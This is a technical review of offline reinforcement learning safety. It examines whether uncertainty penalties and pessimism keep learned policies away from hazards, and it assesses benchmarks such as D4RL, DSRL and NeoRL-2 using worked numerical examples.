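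Sims and colleagues acknowledge that dynamics models for the main offline benchmarks are unusually accurate, which is why value errors dominate there. They expect both model errors and value errors to matter where models are less accurate, and suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty in those cases. They did this on V-D4RL, a version of the benchmark that uses camera images, because a penalty weight of λ = 10 worked better than λ = 0. The combination averaged 37.6, compared with 35.5 for the same base method without RAVL's change.

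RAVL's scores matter for safety because it cannot detect when a dynamics model might be wrong. If the warehouse stairwell begins two steps from a logged position, rollouts last five steps, and every model predicts solid floor, the rollouts will cross the drop. The value functions then receive many consistent updates there and all assign high values to the route, so the robot takes it and falls down the stairs. RAVL still scores within three points of MOBILE on D4RL, so a score in that range can't be good evidence that a penalty detects hazards the model has missed.

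The penalty may still have stopped Hopper and Walker2d from falling, but in these experiments it seems to have done so mainly by preventing absurd value estimates. The model was already accurate and the rule for falls was correct, neither of which is true for a stairwell that is not in the training data.

### High scores with longer rollouts

If the trouble comes from the last state of a short rollout, longer rollouts should reduce it. An H-step target adds up H predicted rewards and multiplies the value of the final state by γᴴ. With γ at 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.08 after 256. In December 2025, Ni and colleagues released NEUBAY, a method that uses this idea and has no uncertainty penalty.

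NEUBAY trains 128 dynamics models, keeps the best 100, and treats each one as a possible version of the real environment. Each rollout uses a single model throughout. The policy takes the episode so far as input, so it can infer what kind of environment it is in and adjust. Training maximises the average return over all the models, whereas a pessimistic method would give more weight to the unfavourable ones.

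Small prediction errors can build up over hundreds of steps, so NEUBAY rescales the signals inside each network to keep predictions from drifting to extreme values. It also ends a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. MOReL gives a large negative reward at that point, but NEUBAY gives none and uses the estimated value of the last state. Uncertainty still limits how far NEUBAY relies on its models, but it doesn't make the policy avoid uncertain states.

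In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. The table compares NEUBAY's average score on each group of tasks with that of the best competing model-based method.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best competing model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL running robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running robots (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
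| Adroit (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven of the 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. On D4RL's running-robot tasks, it did about as well as MOBILE and clearly better than MOPO. It was much weaker in AntMaze, where the robot often got stuck near the start.

NEUBAY also struggled with narrow data, which comes from policies that behave in much the same way every time. It was among the best methods on only three of the 15 datasets that Ni and colleagues classed as narrow, compared with five of the seven with moderately broad coverage. Records from a careful driver or a hospital with strict protocols would probably be narrow too, so this result gives some support to pessimism.

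Comparisons between methods are hard to interpret because the methods differ in many ways. Ni and colleagues therefore added a MOPO-style penalty to NEUBAY and kept everything else the same. They divided the uncertainty by its average over the dataset, so their values of λ, the penalty coefficient, aren't comparable with MOPO's. The Adroit and AntMaze averages leave out datasets where NEUBAY scored close to zero.

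| λ | D4RL running robots | NeoRL running robots | Adroit (3 datasets) | AntMaze (4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

On D4RL's running robots, a small penalty barely changes the average score, and a large one lowers it. The comparison is slightly biased against the penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings with no penalty (λ = 0). The effects on some individual datasets were large. On Hopper's medium dataset, λ = 0.2 raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while on Walker2d's medium dataset it lowered the score from 106.4 to 77.9.

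Other tests support the explanation based on short rollouts. When Ni and colleagues fixed the rollout length at three steps, still without a penalty, scores on the medium datasets fell from 54.2 to 2.2 for Hopper, from 106.4 to 2.4 for Walker2d, and from 78.6 to 41.9 for HalfCheetah. Sims and colleagues had found a similar pattern with the true dynamics, whereas Ni and colleagues used learned models. The estimated values again rose far above the returns the policies achieved.

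Memory contributed less on the locomotion tasks than in AntMaze. A version of NEUBAY that sees only the current state averaged 75.8 on D4RL's locomotion tasks and 66.8 on NeoRL's, so the agent mostly didn't need to adapt during an episode. In AntMaze, where the agent has to navigate a maze, removing memory cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

NEUBAY still does something to keep its value estimates low. It trains ten value functions and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in each target, a milder version of what RAVL does. Ni and colleagues don't count this as pessimism because online methods do it too. When they replaced this part with a more standard algorithm, the average score on D4RL's running robots fell from 80.1 to 70.3. When they also shortened the rollouts, it fell to 23.6. Rollout length mattered most, but keeping the value estimates low clearly helped.

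If D4RL's running tasks contained hazards that only an uncertainty penalty could avoid, removing the penalty should have lowered the average score. The score didn't drop because the danger in these tasks is falling, and NEUBAY, like most of its competitors, is given the simulator's rule for falls and uses settings tuned in the test environment.

### When the penalty does what it was designed for

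Model errors matter more in longer rollouts, and the penalty may too. Ni and colleagues discuss ADM-v2, a 2026 method that uses an uncertainty penalty and runs its model for entire episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In its tests, long rollouts helped most with a strong penalty, and very long ones could hurt performance when the penalty was weak. Sims and colleagues' explanation therefore applies best to methods like MOPO that use short rollouts. A high score for ADM-v2 is better evidence that a penalty can limit the damage from model errors, though only from errors that raise the uncertainty estimate.

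In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe PSPO, which also treats the dynamics model as uncertain and samples from a set of candidate models. It has no uncertainty penalty, but it subtracts from the return when the policy's actions differ from those of a reference policy, and it limits how much the policy can change in each update. They call the approach "pessimism-free" and report better results than leading methods on standard benchmarks.

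PSPO gives more weight to models that fit its current value estimates. A model's weight is proportional to exp(−βF), where β is a positive setting and F is the average squared gap between the current value of a step and the value that the model implies. In the warehouse, suppose one model predicts solid floor and implies a value of 10 for the shortcut, while another correctly predicts the stairwell and implies −90. If the current estimate is 10, the first model has no gap and the second has a squared gap of 10,000. With β at 0.001 and no other steps in the comparison, the model that predicts the stairwell gets a weight of about 0.00005. If the current estimate were −90, the weights would be reversed. Weighting models by their agreement with the value function can filter out one that makes wild predictions, but it can also give almost no weight to the only model that predicts a real danger.

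### Correcting mistakes after deployment

Some of NEUBAY's designers argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) that offline learning should prepare a policy to keep improving once it is in use. They want policies that remember what has happened, try uncertain actions and correct themselves. They point out that an action missing from the data isn't necessarily bad, and that a policy trained never to take it may never learn whether it is. They see adaptability as compatible with safety, because an adaptive policy can still be averse to risk, and one that can recover may cope better with unfamiliar states.

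An experiment from the NEUBAY paper shows the benefit of removing the penalty. An agent chooses 100 times between two slot machines. The first pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the second never appears in the data. With a large enough λ, the agent always plays the first machine. With λ = 0, it tries the second a few times and then settles on whichever seems better. Suppose it needs five tries to decide correctly. If the second machine pays 1 with probability 0.3, the agent loses an average of 5 × 0.2 = 1 on those tries. If the probability is 0.7, the agent gains an average of 100 × 0.2 = 20 by staying with the second machine.

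This reasoning holds only if mistakes do little harm. If each try of the second machine also had a 10% chance of killing somebody, five tries would have a 41% chance of killing at least one person, and the agent could not undo a death by learning from it. An agent can recover from a wrong turn in a maze, but not from entering a hazardous state.

Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation during use, and say that uncertainty penalties can be restored where safety is critical. Users would then have to choose λ, and D4RL is of little use for this because NEUBAY performs better on its running tasks when λ is close to zero.

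## Why staying near the data looks safe

Pessimism could protect an agent without detecting hazards, simply by keeping it within data that contain nothing dangerous. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper by Li, Misra, Kolobov and Cheng, makes the strongest case for this idea, with proofs and about 16,000 training runs. The experiments also give a reason for caution about benchmarks, because some agents scored well on D4RL after training on rewards unrelated to the task.

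### A constraint that nobody wrote down

Li and colleagues use the term *survival instinct* for a pessimistic learner's tendency to stay within the data. The dataset fixes the reward only for the steps it contains, and a sufficiently pessimistic learner has to find a policy that does well under every reward function that matches the data. One such function subtracts a huge amount for each unseen step, so a policy that leaves the data does badly under it.

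The learner therefore behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem. Let c(s, a) be 1 if a state-action pair is outside the support and 0 if it is inside. The problem is then to

maximise the expected return, subject to the expected total of c being 0.

The reward labels only decide which policy the learner picks among those that stay inside.

This constraint applies to the whole future, so it is stronger than copying logged actions. Suppose the driving logs show the car 20 metres from the pedestrian, but a safety driver always took over before the collision and the recording stopped there. Behaviour cloning may copy the approach, but a pessimistic learner assigns a very low value to the missing continuation, which favours braking earlier.

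The proof covers MOReL and a version of MOPO. For MOPO, it assumes that the penalty at every unseen step roughly equals the largest possible return. In practice the penalty can be far smaller, as at the warehouse stairwell, and the policy is then not fully constrained to stay near the data. Li and colleagues ran no experiments with model-based methods and list this as a question for future work.

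### Data that reward survival

Staying near the data helps only if policies that do so perform well on the real task. A dataset has *positive data bias* if they perform well even when the reward labels are wrong. The formal measure uses a class of wrong rewards and considers, for each one, the policies that score highest under it without leaving the data's support. If the worst of all these policies falls short of the best possible true return by ε, the bias is 1/ε. Data from an optimal policy have infinite bias, because any policy that stays within them acts optimally.

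*Length bias* is a more common form, in which longer episodes are also better. In Hopper's medium dataset, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, because the robot collects reward only until it falls. A policy that stays in familiar states for as long as possible will therefore also keep the robot hopping.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a five-by-five grid containing lava and a key. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for every other move. Of the dataset's 500 episodes, 100 follow the best route to the key and 400 follow a single route into the lava. An episode ends when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the 20-step limit.

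Behaviour cloning copies the most common route and ends up in the lava, with a return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic method for small problems, assigns the lowest possible value to any state where the data record no action. It reaches the key and earns 0.92, the best possible return. It does exactly the same when trained with rewards that are all zero, random or negated.

With negated rewards, touching lava gives +1 and reaching the key gives −1. Suppose the lowest possible value is −10, and the learner assigns it wherever the data end. The lava route gives +1 and then leaves the data, so its total is about −9. The data cover all 20 steps of the key route, so its total is about −1. The learner therefore picks the key, even though the reward labels favour the lava.

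This result depends on where the recording stops. The agent can walk through lava in this grid, so the lava episodes could have continued for all 20 steps. PEVI would then go into the lava with either negated or zero rewards. It subtracts β/√n for a step that appears n times in the data, where β sets the strength of its pessimism. It would subtract β/√400 = 0.05β for the step towards the lava where the two routes split, and β/√100 = 0.1β for the step towards the key. With zero rewards, PEVI would favour the lava route because its steps appear more often and so have a smaller penalty.

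### Training with the wrong reward

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced the rewards in D4RL datasets with zeros or a constant. Many algorithms still performed well, though performance dropped sharply in Maze2D, where the logged agent travels to random goals.

Li and colleagues tested five algorithms with three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The algorithms were CQL, IQL, ATAC, PSPI and the Decision Transformer. ATAC and PSPI judge a policy by an unfavourable value estimate that still fits the data, while the Decision Transformer predicts actions from past steps and a desired return. The table shows ATAC's normalised scores on five datasets, averaged over ten training runs.

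| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper's medium dataset, training with each of the three wrong rewards led to higher scores than training with the true one. The robot also stayed upright longer. Episodes averaged 457 steps in the data, 808 after training with the true reward, and more than 997 with each wrong reward.

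However, a robot can stay upright without doing the task. When PSPI trained on Hopper's medium-replay data with negated rewards, every test episode ran for the full 1,000 steps, but the score was only 31.0, about what a robot gets by standing still.

HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so they have no length bias. With wrong rewards, most algorithms did at best about as well as behaviour cloning. The medium-expert dataset mixes good and mediocre running, and only the reward indicates which the learner should prefer. The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d also offer many ways to stay within the data, and wrong rewards reduced performance more there than on the medium datasets. More varied data can therefore make a learner more dependent on correct rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) similarly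 found that simple reward labels were good enough in easy driving settings, but that policies needed better labels when something blocked the car's view of a pedestrian.

Li and colleagues gave the wrong-reward agents some help by removing the transitions in which Hopper or Walker2d fell. Otherwise, the learner would treat the end of an episode as a permanent state within the data, and a policy could "survive" by falling. The removal puts falls outside the data's support, which gives the learner information about danger, much as the termination rule does for model-based methods.

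To check the effect of this removal, they also trained with the true reward and no falls. ATAC's score on Hopper's medium dataset barely changed, from 84.8 to 88.1. On Walker2d's medium dataset, IQL dropped from 78.4 to 39.3 and CQL from 81.4 to 2.1. CQL scored 2.0 there with zero rewards, so removing the falls may have contributed more to its failure than zeroing the rewards.

Li and colleagues also used the true reward for tuning. For every algorithm except the Decision Transformer, they tried up to four settings for each dataset and reward, and kept the one with the best true score in the simulator. Someone without the correct reward could not choose settings this way.

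How episodes ended also mattered in a second set of experiments, on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World suite. Even with wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI usually matched or beat behaviour cloning. But Li and colleagues had changed the simulator so that reaching the goal ended the episode. Without that change, every episode would last 500 steps whether it succeeded or failed, and the data would generally have no positive bias.

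### Putting a number on the bias

Li and colleagues propose estimating a dataset's bias as

J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0),

where J* is the best achievable return and the other three are the true returns of policies trained with each wrong reward. Using ATAC's normalised scores for Hopper's medium dataset, and taking 100 as the best, this gives 100 / (100 − 91.5) ≈ 11.8. HalfCheetah's medium dataset gets 100 / (100 − 41.4) ≈ 1.7.

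The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data. CQL's lowest score with a wrong reward on Hopper's medium dataset was 36.9, which gives an estimate of only 100 / (100 − 36.9) ≈ 1.6. A low estimate may therefore mean that the algorithm failed to exploit a bias in the data.

A score of 90 on Hopper's medium dataset is weak evidence that a method uses rewards well, since ATAC scored higher without any rewards. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control whenever researchers evaluate an offline algorithm. The control would also help with questions about safety. If a policy stays upright after training on zero rewards, that behavior comes from how the trajectories in the dataset ended, and a dataset whose trajectories ended differently might not produce it.

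### Two conditions for safety

The theory implies that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the data, then a sufficiently pessimistic learner will visit only safe states with high probability. The risk of leaving the data's support shrinks as pessimism and the amount of data increase. The proof does not cover the difficulty of finding such a policy.

Li and colleagues consider the first condition mild because engineers can filter out unsafe states afterwards, which works if someone can recognise those states. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) points out that logs collected without safety instruments lack cost labels, and that having experts label every step is impractical at scale.

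The second condition can fail even when every state in the data is safe. Suppose the warehouse logs cover only the southern aisles, but a new shift starts at the north end. The robot then starts outside the support, whatever its policy. Filtering can also disconnect the data. If every logged route from the loading bay to the shelves crosses a dangerous junction, deleting the junction leaves no complete route. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) similarly find in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* that the available demonstrations often limit methods that learn a safe region from offline data.

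### Deleting every costly step

To test the guarantee, Li and colleagues used 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated tasks with cost labels. They deleted every transition with a cost above zero, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the ordinary reward. A policy counted as safe if its average total cost per episode was at most 34.29.

ATAC and PSPI have no safety mechanism, yet ATAC met this limit on nine of the 16 datasets and PSPI on six. The best specialised algorithm for each dataset, which had access to the costs and the full data, met it on seven. Most of the failures outside the circle tasks were narrow, but on the four circle tasks the costs were 2.4 to 6 times the limit.

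Li and colleagues suspect that the circle datasets are hard to learn from, since other methods also did poorly on them. That doesn't fully explain the failures, because on one of the four, a specialised method that used the full dataset kept its cost to 0.69 times the limit, while ATAC's cost was 2.79 times the limit. Deleting the costly steps may have removed something useful, or ATAC may not have been pessimistic enough.

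The successes also fall short of what the guarantee describes. The lowest cost either method achieved was 0.51 of the limit, or about 17 per episode. The training data contained no costly steps, so even this policy regularly strayed outside the data. That might be acceptable if a cost represents a minor bump, but not if it represents a death.

The researchers needed cost labels to delete the steps, and they used costs again when choosing among four settings in test runs, so the learner did not recognise the hazards by itself. The experiment is still good evidence that filtering can replace a specialised algorithm on some tasks.

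The length of what is deleted also matters. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained policies by behaviour cloning on 15 tasks with cost labels. Cloning only whole episodes that stayed within the cost budget produced safe policies on 12 tasks, while filtering short segments did so on only two. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes many steps, and that selecting fragments breaks up the behaviour. A pessimistic learner should handle fragments better than a cloned policy because it can plan ahead, but their result is still a reason for caution about deleting single steps.

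### When the harm is in the data

The survival instinct works against safety if the logs contain harmful behaviour that nobody has labelled or removed. When Haroon and Fleming cloned all the logs, the policies exceeded the cost budget on at least 12 of the 15 tasks. On a version of HalfCheetah with a speed limit and a budget of 20, the cost was 106 after cloning all the logs and 3 after cloning only the safe episodes. *SafeMIL* (2025) also warns that imitating logs can produce risky policies if some of the logged behaviour is undesirable.

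Correct rewards don't always solve this. Suppose the warehouse logs cover only a busy corridor, where each delivery earns 10 points but one trip in 20 injures somebody, which loses 100. The average return is 10 − 5 = 5. An unused aisle would return 8, and the dynamics model predicts this correctly, with an uncertainty of 0.5. At λ = 1, the aisle's penalised return is 7.5, so the robot switches to it. At λ = 10, it is 3, so the robot stays in the corridor and keeps injuring people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a bias in the data can conflict with the user's intent, and that even the right reward may not correct it.

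Haroon and Fleming offer a partial check on the data. People judge whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes exceeded the cost budget, and a statistical test uses their answers to certify a selection of episodes. In the main experiments, the chance of certifying a selection with more than 25% unsafe episodes was at most 10%. The procedure certifies nothing if it can't meet this standard, and it certified selections on four of the 15 tasks. Up to a quarter of the episodes in a certified selection can still be unsafe, far from what Li and colleagues' guarantee requires of the data. The certificate also doesn't cover the policy.

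*OSIL* (2026) instead uses examples of bad behaviour to teach an agent what to avoid, but warns that the agent may fail to avoid harms missing from those examples. Keeping to known safe behaviour has an advantage here because it doesn't require an example of every possible accident.

### Learning inside a safe support

Some recent methods make the safe region an explicit part of training. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) start with a behaviour policy that they assume never leaves a safe set of states. They note that the usual offline constraints don't imply safety, because the data may include unsafe states, and that a learner with purely safe data can still overestimate the value of unsafe actions.

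Their remedy is to penalise differences from the safe behaviour policy. The final policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

b(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / w),

where b is the probability under the behaviour policy, with a small amount added so that no action has probability zero, and w is the weight of the penalty. Suppose b gives a familiar action 99% and an unseen one 1%, and their estimated values are 5 and 9. With w = 1, the new policy takes the unseen action about 36% of the time. With w = 4, it does so about 3% of the time. As with MOPO's λ, the penalty discourages the unseen action but doesn't rule it out.

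Lim and colleagues tested the method on crossing a small frozen lake with holes and on balancing a pole on a cart. Among policies that achieved the maximum return on the pole task, theirs tilted the pole least. But when the method had a poor estimate of the behaviour policy, it became too cautious and scored badly.

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a hard limit instead. The learner receives safe demonstrations that may be slow, fast demonstrations that may be unsafe, and a larger set of unlabelled ones. It imitates the fast demonstrations as closely as possible, but only with state-action pairs that the safe demonstrations cover. Suppose a safe driver takes a slow road on nine trips out of ten and an equally safe, quicker road on the tenth. A penalty for differing from that driver pulls the policy towards the same mixture. A policy trained with DexDICE can take the quicker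 road every time if the fast demonstrations use it too.

In theory, with high probability, the ideal DexDICE policy never enters an unsafe region. The method needs at least one policy that stays where the safe and fast demonstrations overlap. In practice, it uses a classifier to estimate what the safe demonstrations cover. Someone still has to know which demonstrations are safe, but the method does not need a list of hazards or a cost for each step.

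## Datasets in which hazards are present and labelled

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, short for Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning, because D4RL and similar benchmarks had no explicit safety constraints. A journal version with the same title (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes it more fully. DSRL uses D4RL's format but adds a cost to each recorded step to mark unsafe behaviour, which makes it easier to keep an agent to safe behaviour. Researchers report cost separately from reward.

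### How DSRL is built

The suite has 38 tasks and about 75,000 recorded episodes from three simulators. Safety Gymnasium supplies 21. In 16 of these, a simple robot called Point or Car has to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles without breaking a safety rule, such as a ban on touching obstacles. In the other five, a robot such as HalfCheetah or Hopper has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Bullet Safety Gym adds eight similar but shorter tasks, some of which use a drone, and MetaDrive adds nine driving tasks in which collisions, leaving the road and speeding all count as safety violations.

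Liu and colleagues collected the robot data by training agents online with several safe reinforcement learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost threshold. The resulting behaviour ranges from cautious at a low threshold to reckless at a high one. For the driving data, they varied the aggressiveness of a standard driver model.

The cost-reward plot for each task shows every episode as a point, with total cost on one axis and total reward on the other. On the speed-limit tasks and in Bullet Safety Gym, the best reward generally rises with the cost, so an agent has to give up some reward to be safe. The pattern is less clear when the Point or Car robot has to reach goals, because the starting layout is random. In some layouts the robot can go straight to the goal without a violation, so an episode with no cost doesn't prove that the robot behaved carefully.

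Liu and colleagues discarded some episodes where many were clustered together, to keep the data diverse. This can make dangerous episodes much more common than in the original data. For example, keeping 100 careful and 100 reckless episodes from a log of 9,900 careful and 100 reckless ones would raise the reckless share from 1% to 50%.

### Passing on average

DSRL has two scores:

normalised reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

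normalised cost = C / κ

R and C are the policy's average total reward and cost per episode, R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest recorded rewards for the task, and κ is the cost threshold. The 2023 version multiplies the reward score by 100. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1.

Because C is an average, a policy can count as safe and still have very bad episodes. Suppose the threshold is 40 and the test has 20 episodes. One policy has no cost in 15 episodes and a cost of 120, three times the threshold, in the other five. Its average cost is 5 × 120 / 20 = 30, so its normalised cost is 0.75 and it passes. Another policy has a cost of 42 in every episode, so its normalised cost is 1.05 and it fails.

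This is a reasonable way to score harms that add up, such as wear on a machine or time spent slightly over a speed limit, but it doesn't suit fatal accidents. If a cost of 1 stood for a fatal crash that ended the episode, no policy could exceed a threshold of 40. To allow at most one fatal crash in 1,000 trips, the threshold would have to be 0.001, and 20 test episodes would be far too few to check it.

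Liu and colleagues also average over three cost thresholds (20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere). They train each method separately for each threshold, with three random seeds and 20 test episodes each. A method with costs of 30, 32 and 32 at the three Safety Gymnasium thresholds has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.9, so it passes despite exceeding the strictest limit by 50%. A policy with the same cost at every threshold would pass with any cost up to about 34.29. Li and colleagues used this limit when they deleted every costly step from the data.

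### Which methods pass

Liu and colleagues tested seven methods. BC-All imitates all the data, while BC-Safe imitates only episodes within the cost limit. CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, predicts actions from a desired reward and a remaining cost budget. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add an adjustable penalty on cost to methods that stay close to logged actions. CPQ penalises unsafe and unseen actions. COptiDICE optimises how often the policy visits each state and action, subject to the cost limit.

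The table gives average normalised reward and cost for each simulator, and the number of tasks on which the method's average cost was within the limit.

| Method | Tasks passed (of 38) | Safety Gymnasium: reward, cost | Bullet Safety Gym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 7 | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 31 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
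| CDT | 21 | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 14 | 0.39, 2.70 | 0.48, 3.80 | 0.02, 0.39 |
| CPQ | 20 | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 |

The simplest way to use the labels is to discard the unsafe episodes and copy the rest. This method passed by far the most tasks, though it earned less reward than CDT. CPQ was erratic. In MetaDrive it had almost no cost but earned less reward than the worst recorded episode, so the car probably barely drove. On one button-pressing task, its cost was 12.5 times the limit.

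Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to errors in estimating cost. A small error in estimated reward rarely matters much, but if the limit is 40 and a method estimates a policy's cost as 38 when it is really 42, the method will wrongly accept that policy.

None of the seven methods penalises the uncertainty of a dynamics model, so these results don't show how MOPO or MOReL would perform. As with D4RL, the researchers tuned settings by running policies in the simulator, where violations harm nobody.

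Newer methods pass more tasks. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their method, B2R, passes 35 of the 38 under the same three-threshold procedure. Like BC-Safe, B2R discards every episode over the limit, but it also adjusts the cost budget recorded with the episodes it keeps. If the limit is 20 and an episode's total cost is 12, B2R adds 8 to the remaining budget at every step, so the episode appears to start with a budget of 20. The policy can then learn how to act with a full budget from every safe episode, rather than only from those with a cost close to 20.

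Two of B2R's three failures were on tasks where Car drives in circles, and its costs there were about twice the limit. Su and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee, but it requires small errors in predicting cost, and they acknowledge that this condition can fail in states far from the data.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, FOCAL, met the limit on all 26 tasks tested. The limits were stricter than DSRL's, at 10 for Safety Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, but the tasks exclude the two circle tasks on which B2R failed and every task that uses the Point robot. An earlier method, FISOR, also met the limits on all 26 tasks, but with lower average rewards on the robot tasks.

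FOCAL estimates whether any policy could avoid all future violations from a given state. It trains the policy to increase reward if one could, and to reduce future violations otherwise. This estimate is much closer to the idea of an irrecoverable state than a total cost is, and it could let an agent act before a violation becomes inevitable. But FOCAL learns to distinguish these states from cost labels, so it needs examples of the harm or of something similar.

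Keswani and colleagues point out that the test still measures average cost per episode, not whether every state was safe. In one of their results, on a task where Car has to reach goals, FOCAL's normalised cost averaged 0.65 over three training runs, below the limit of 1, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so one run must have had nearly all the cost, at about 1.9 times the limit. On the two tasks where Car presses buttons, FOCAL stayed within the limit but earned roughly as little reward as the worst recorded episode.

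Whether an algorithm passes also depends heavily on the cost limit. On the nine Safety Gymnasium tasks that Keswani and colleagues used, CDT's normalised cost averages 0.85 in DSRL's results and 3.65 in theirs.

### Trading reward against a known cost

DSRL's hazards are labelled, like the falls down the stairwell in the warehouse example. In *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define the problem as learning from a dataset of both safe and unsafe episodes, with the goal of maximising reward while keeping expected cost below a threshold. A learner can therefore estimate how much cost each kind of behaviour brings and choose accordingly.

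An uncertainty penalty helps little here because it is small where the data cover a hazard well. A good DSRL score is evidence that a method can use cost labels, but it is little evidence about whether the method would stop at a stairwell that no logged robot had approached. Liu and colleagues provide filters that delete episodes by cost and reward, so researchers can give the learner less information, but their main results use the full datasets.

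Many of the violations are also recoverable. A robot that exceeds the speed limit can slow down and continue the episode. In one circle task, a recorded episode of at most 500 steps has a total cost of 400, which suggests that the robot broke the rule for most of it. MetaDrive's collisions are more serious and would count as hazardous states if they represented real crashes. But the score adds their cost to the costs of speeding and leaving the road, so a reader can't tell from the total how many collisions there were.

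Real logs often record violations. Hospitals record deaths, and companies that run vehicles or machinery usually keep accident reports. An engineer with such records should use them, and it would be odd to judge a method only on how well it works without them. DSRL is a suitable test of how well a method uses these records, and it also corrects a serious flaw in D4RL's score, which measures only reward. On HalfCheetah with a speed limit, BCQ-Lag earned a normalised reward of 1.05 and CDT earned 1.00, so a test of reward alone would rank BCQ-Lag first. However, BCQ-Lag incurred 18 times the permitted cost, while CDT incurred 0.01 times.

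The reply is weaker where the records are incomplete or wrong. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong records by disguising up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as low-cost, high-reward ones. In Safety Gymnasium, CPQ's reward then fell sharply and its cost rose. Even complete and accurate records contain only accidents that have already happened.

### Near-real tasks and a hidden speed limit

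Some industrial logs contain no violations because the existing controller never breaks the rules. Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) built the *NeoRL-2* benchmark around problems like this that they had met in practice. Its seven tasks cover water flow in a pipeline, insulin dosing, rocket landing, a Hopper on surfaces with varying friction, two masses joined by springs, a nuclear fusion device, and a HalfCheetah with a speed limit. Their difficulties include delayed effects, outside influences such as wind, safety constraints and very small datasets.

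SafetyHalfCheetah imposes a penalty of 100 when the robot exceeds a speed of 3.2096. The robot never exceeds this speed in the training data, so the data contain no examples of the penalty. A dynamics model trained on these data could easily predict that running faster earns more reward, just as the models in the warehouse predicted that the floor would continue.

The table shows normalised scores on this task and two others. "Data" is the score of the recorded behaviour, and RAMBO is a method that trains its dynamics model to be unfavourable to the policy.

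| | SafetyHalfCheetah | Insulin dosing | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 73.56 | 73.87 | 48.75 |
| Behaviour cloning | 70.16 | 75.07 | 55.24 |
| CQL | 71.18 | 10.99 | 55.86 |
| TD3+BC | 68.58 | 74.21 | 54.64 |
| MOPO | 23.71 | 34.64 | −11.60 |
| MOBILE | 8.68 | 9.29 | 5.02 |
| RAMBO | −422.43 | 10.80 | 59.63 |

Gao and colleagues tested nine methods on SafetyHalfCheetah and chose each method's settings by its test score, but none beat the recorded behaviour. The two methods that penalise a model's uncertainty, MOPO and MOBILE, did much worse than behaviour cloning, as one would expect if the penalty failed to keep them below the limit.

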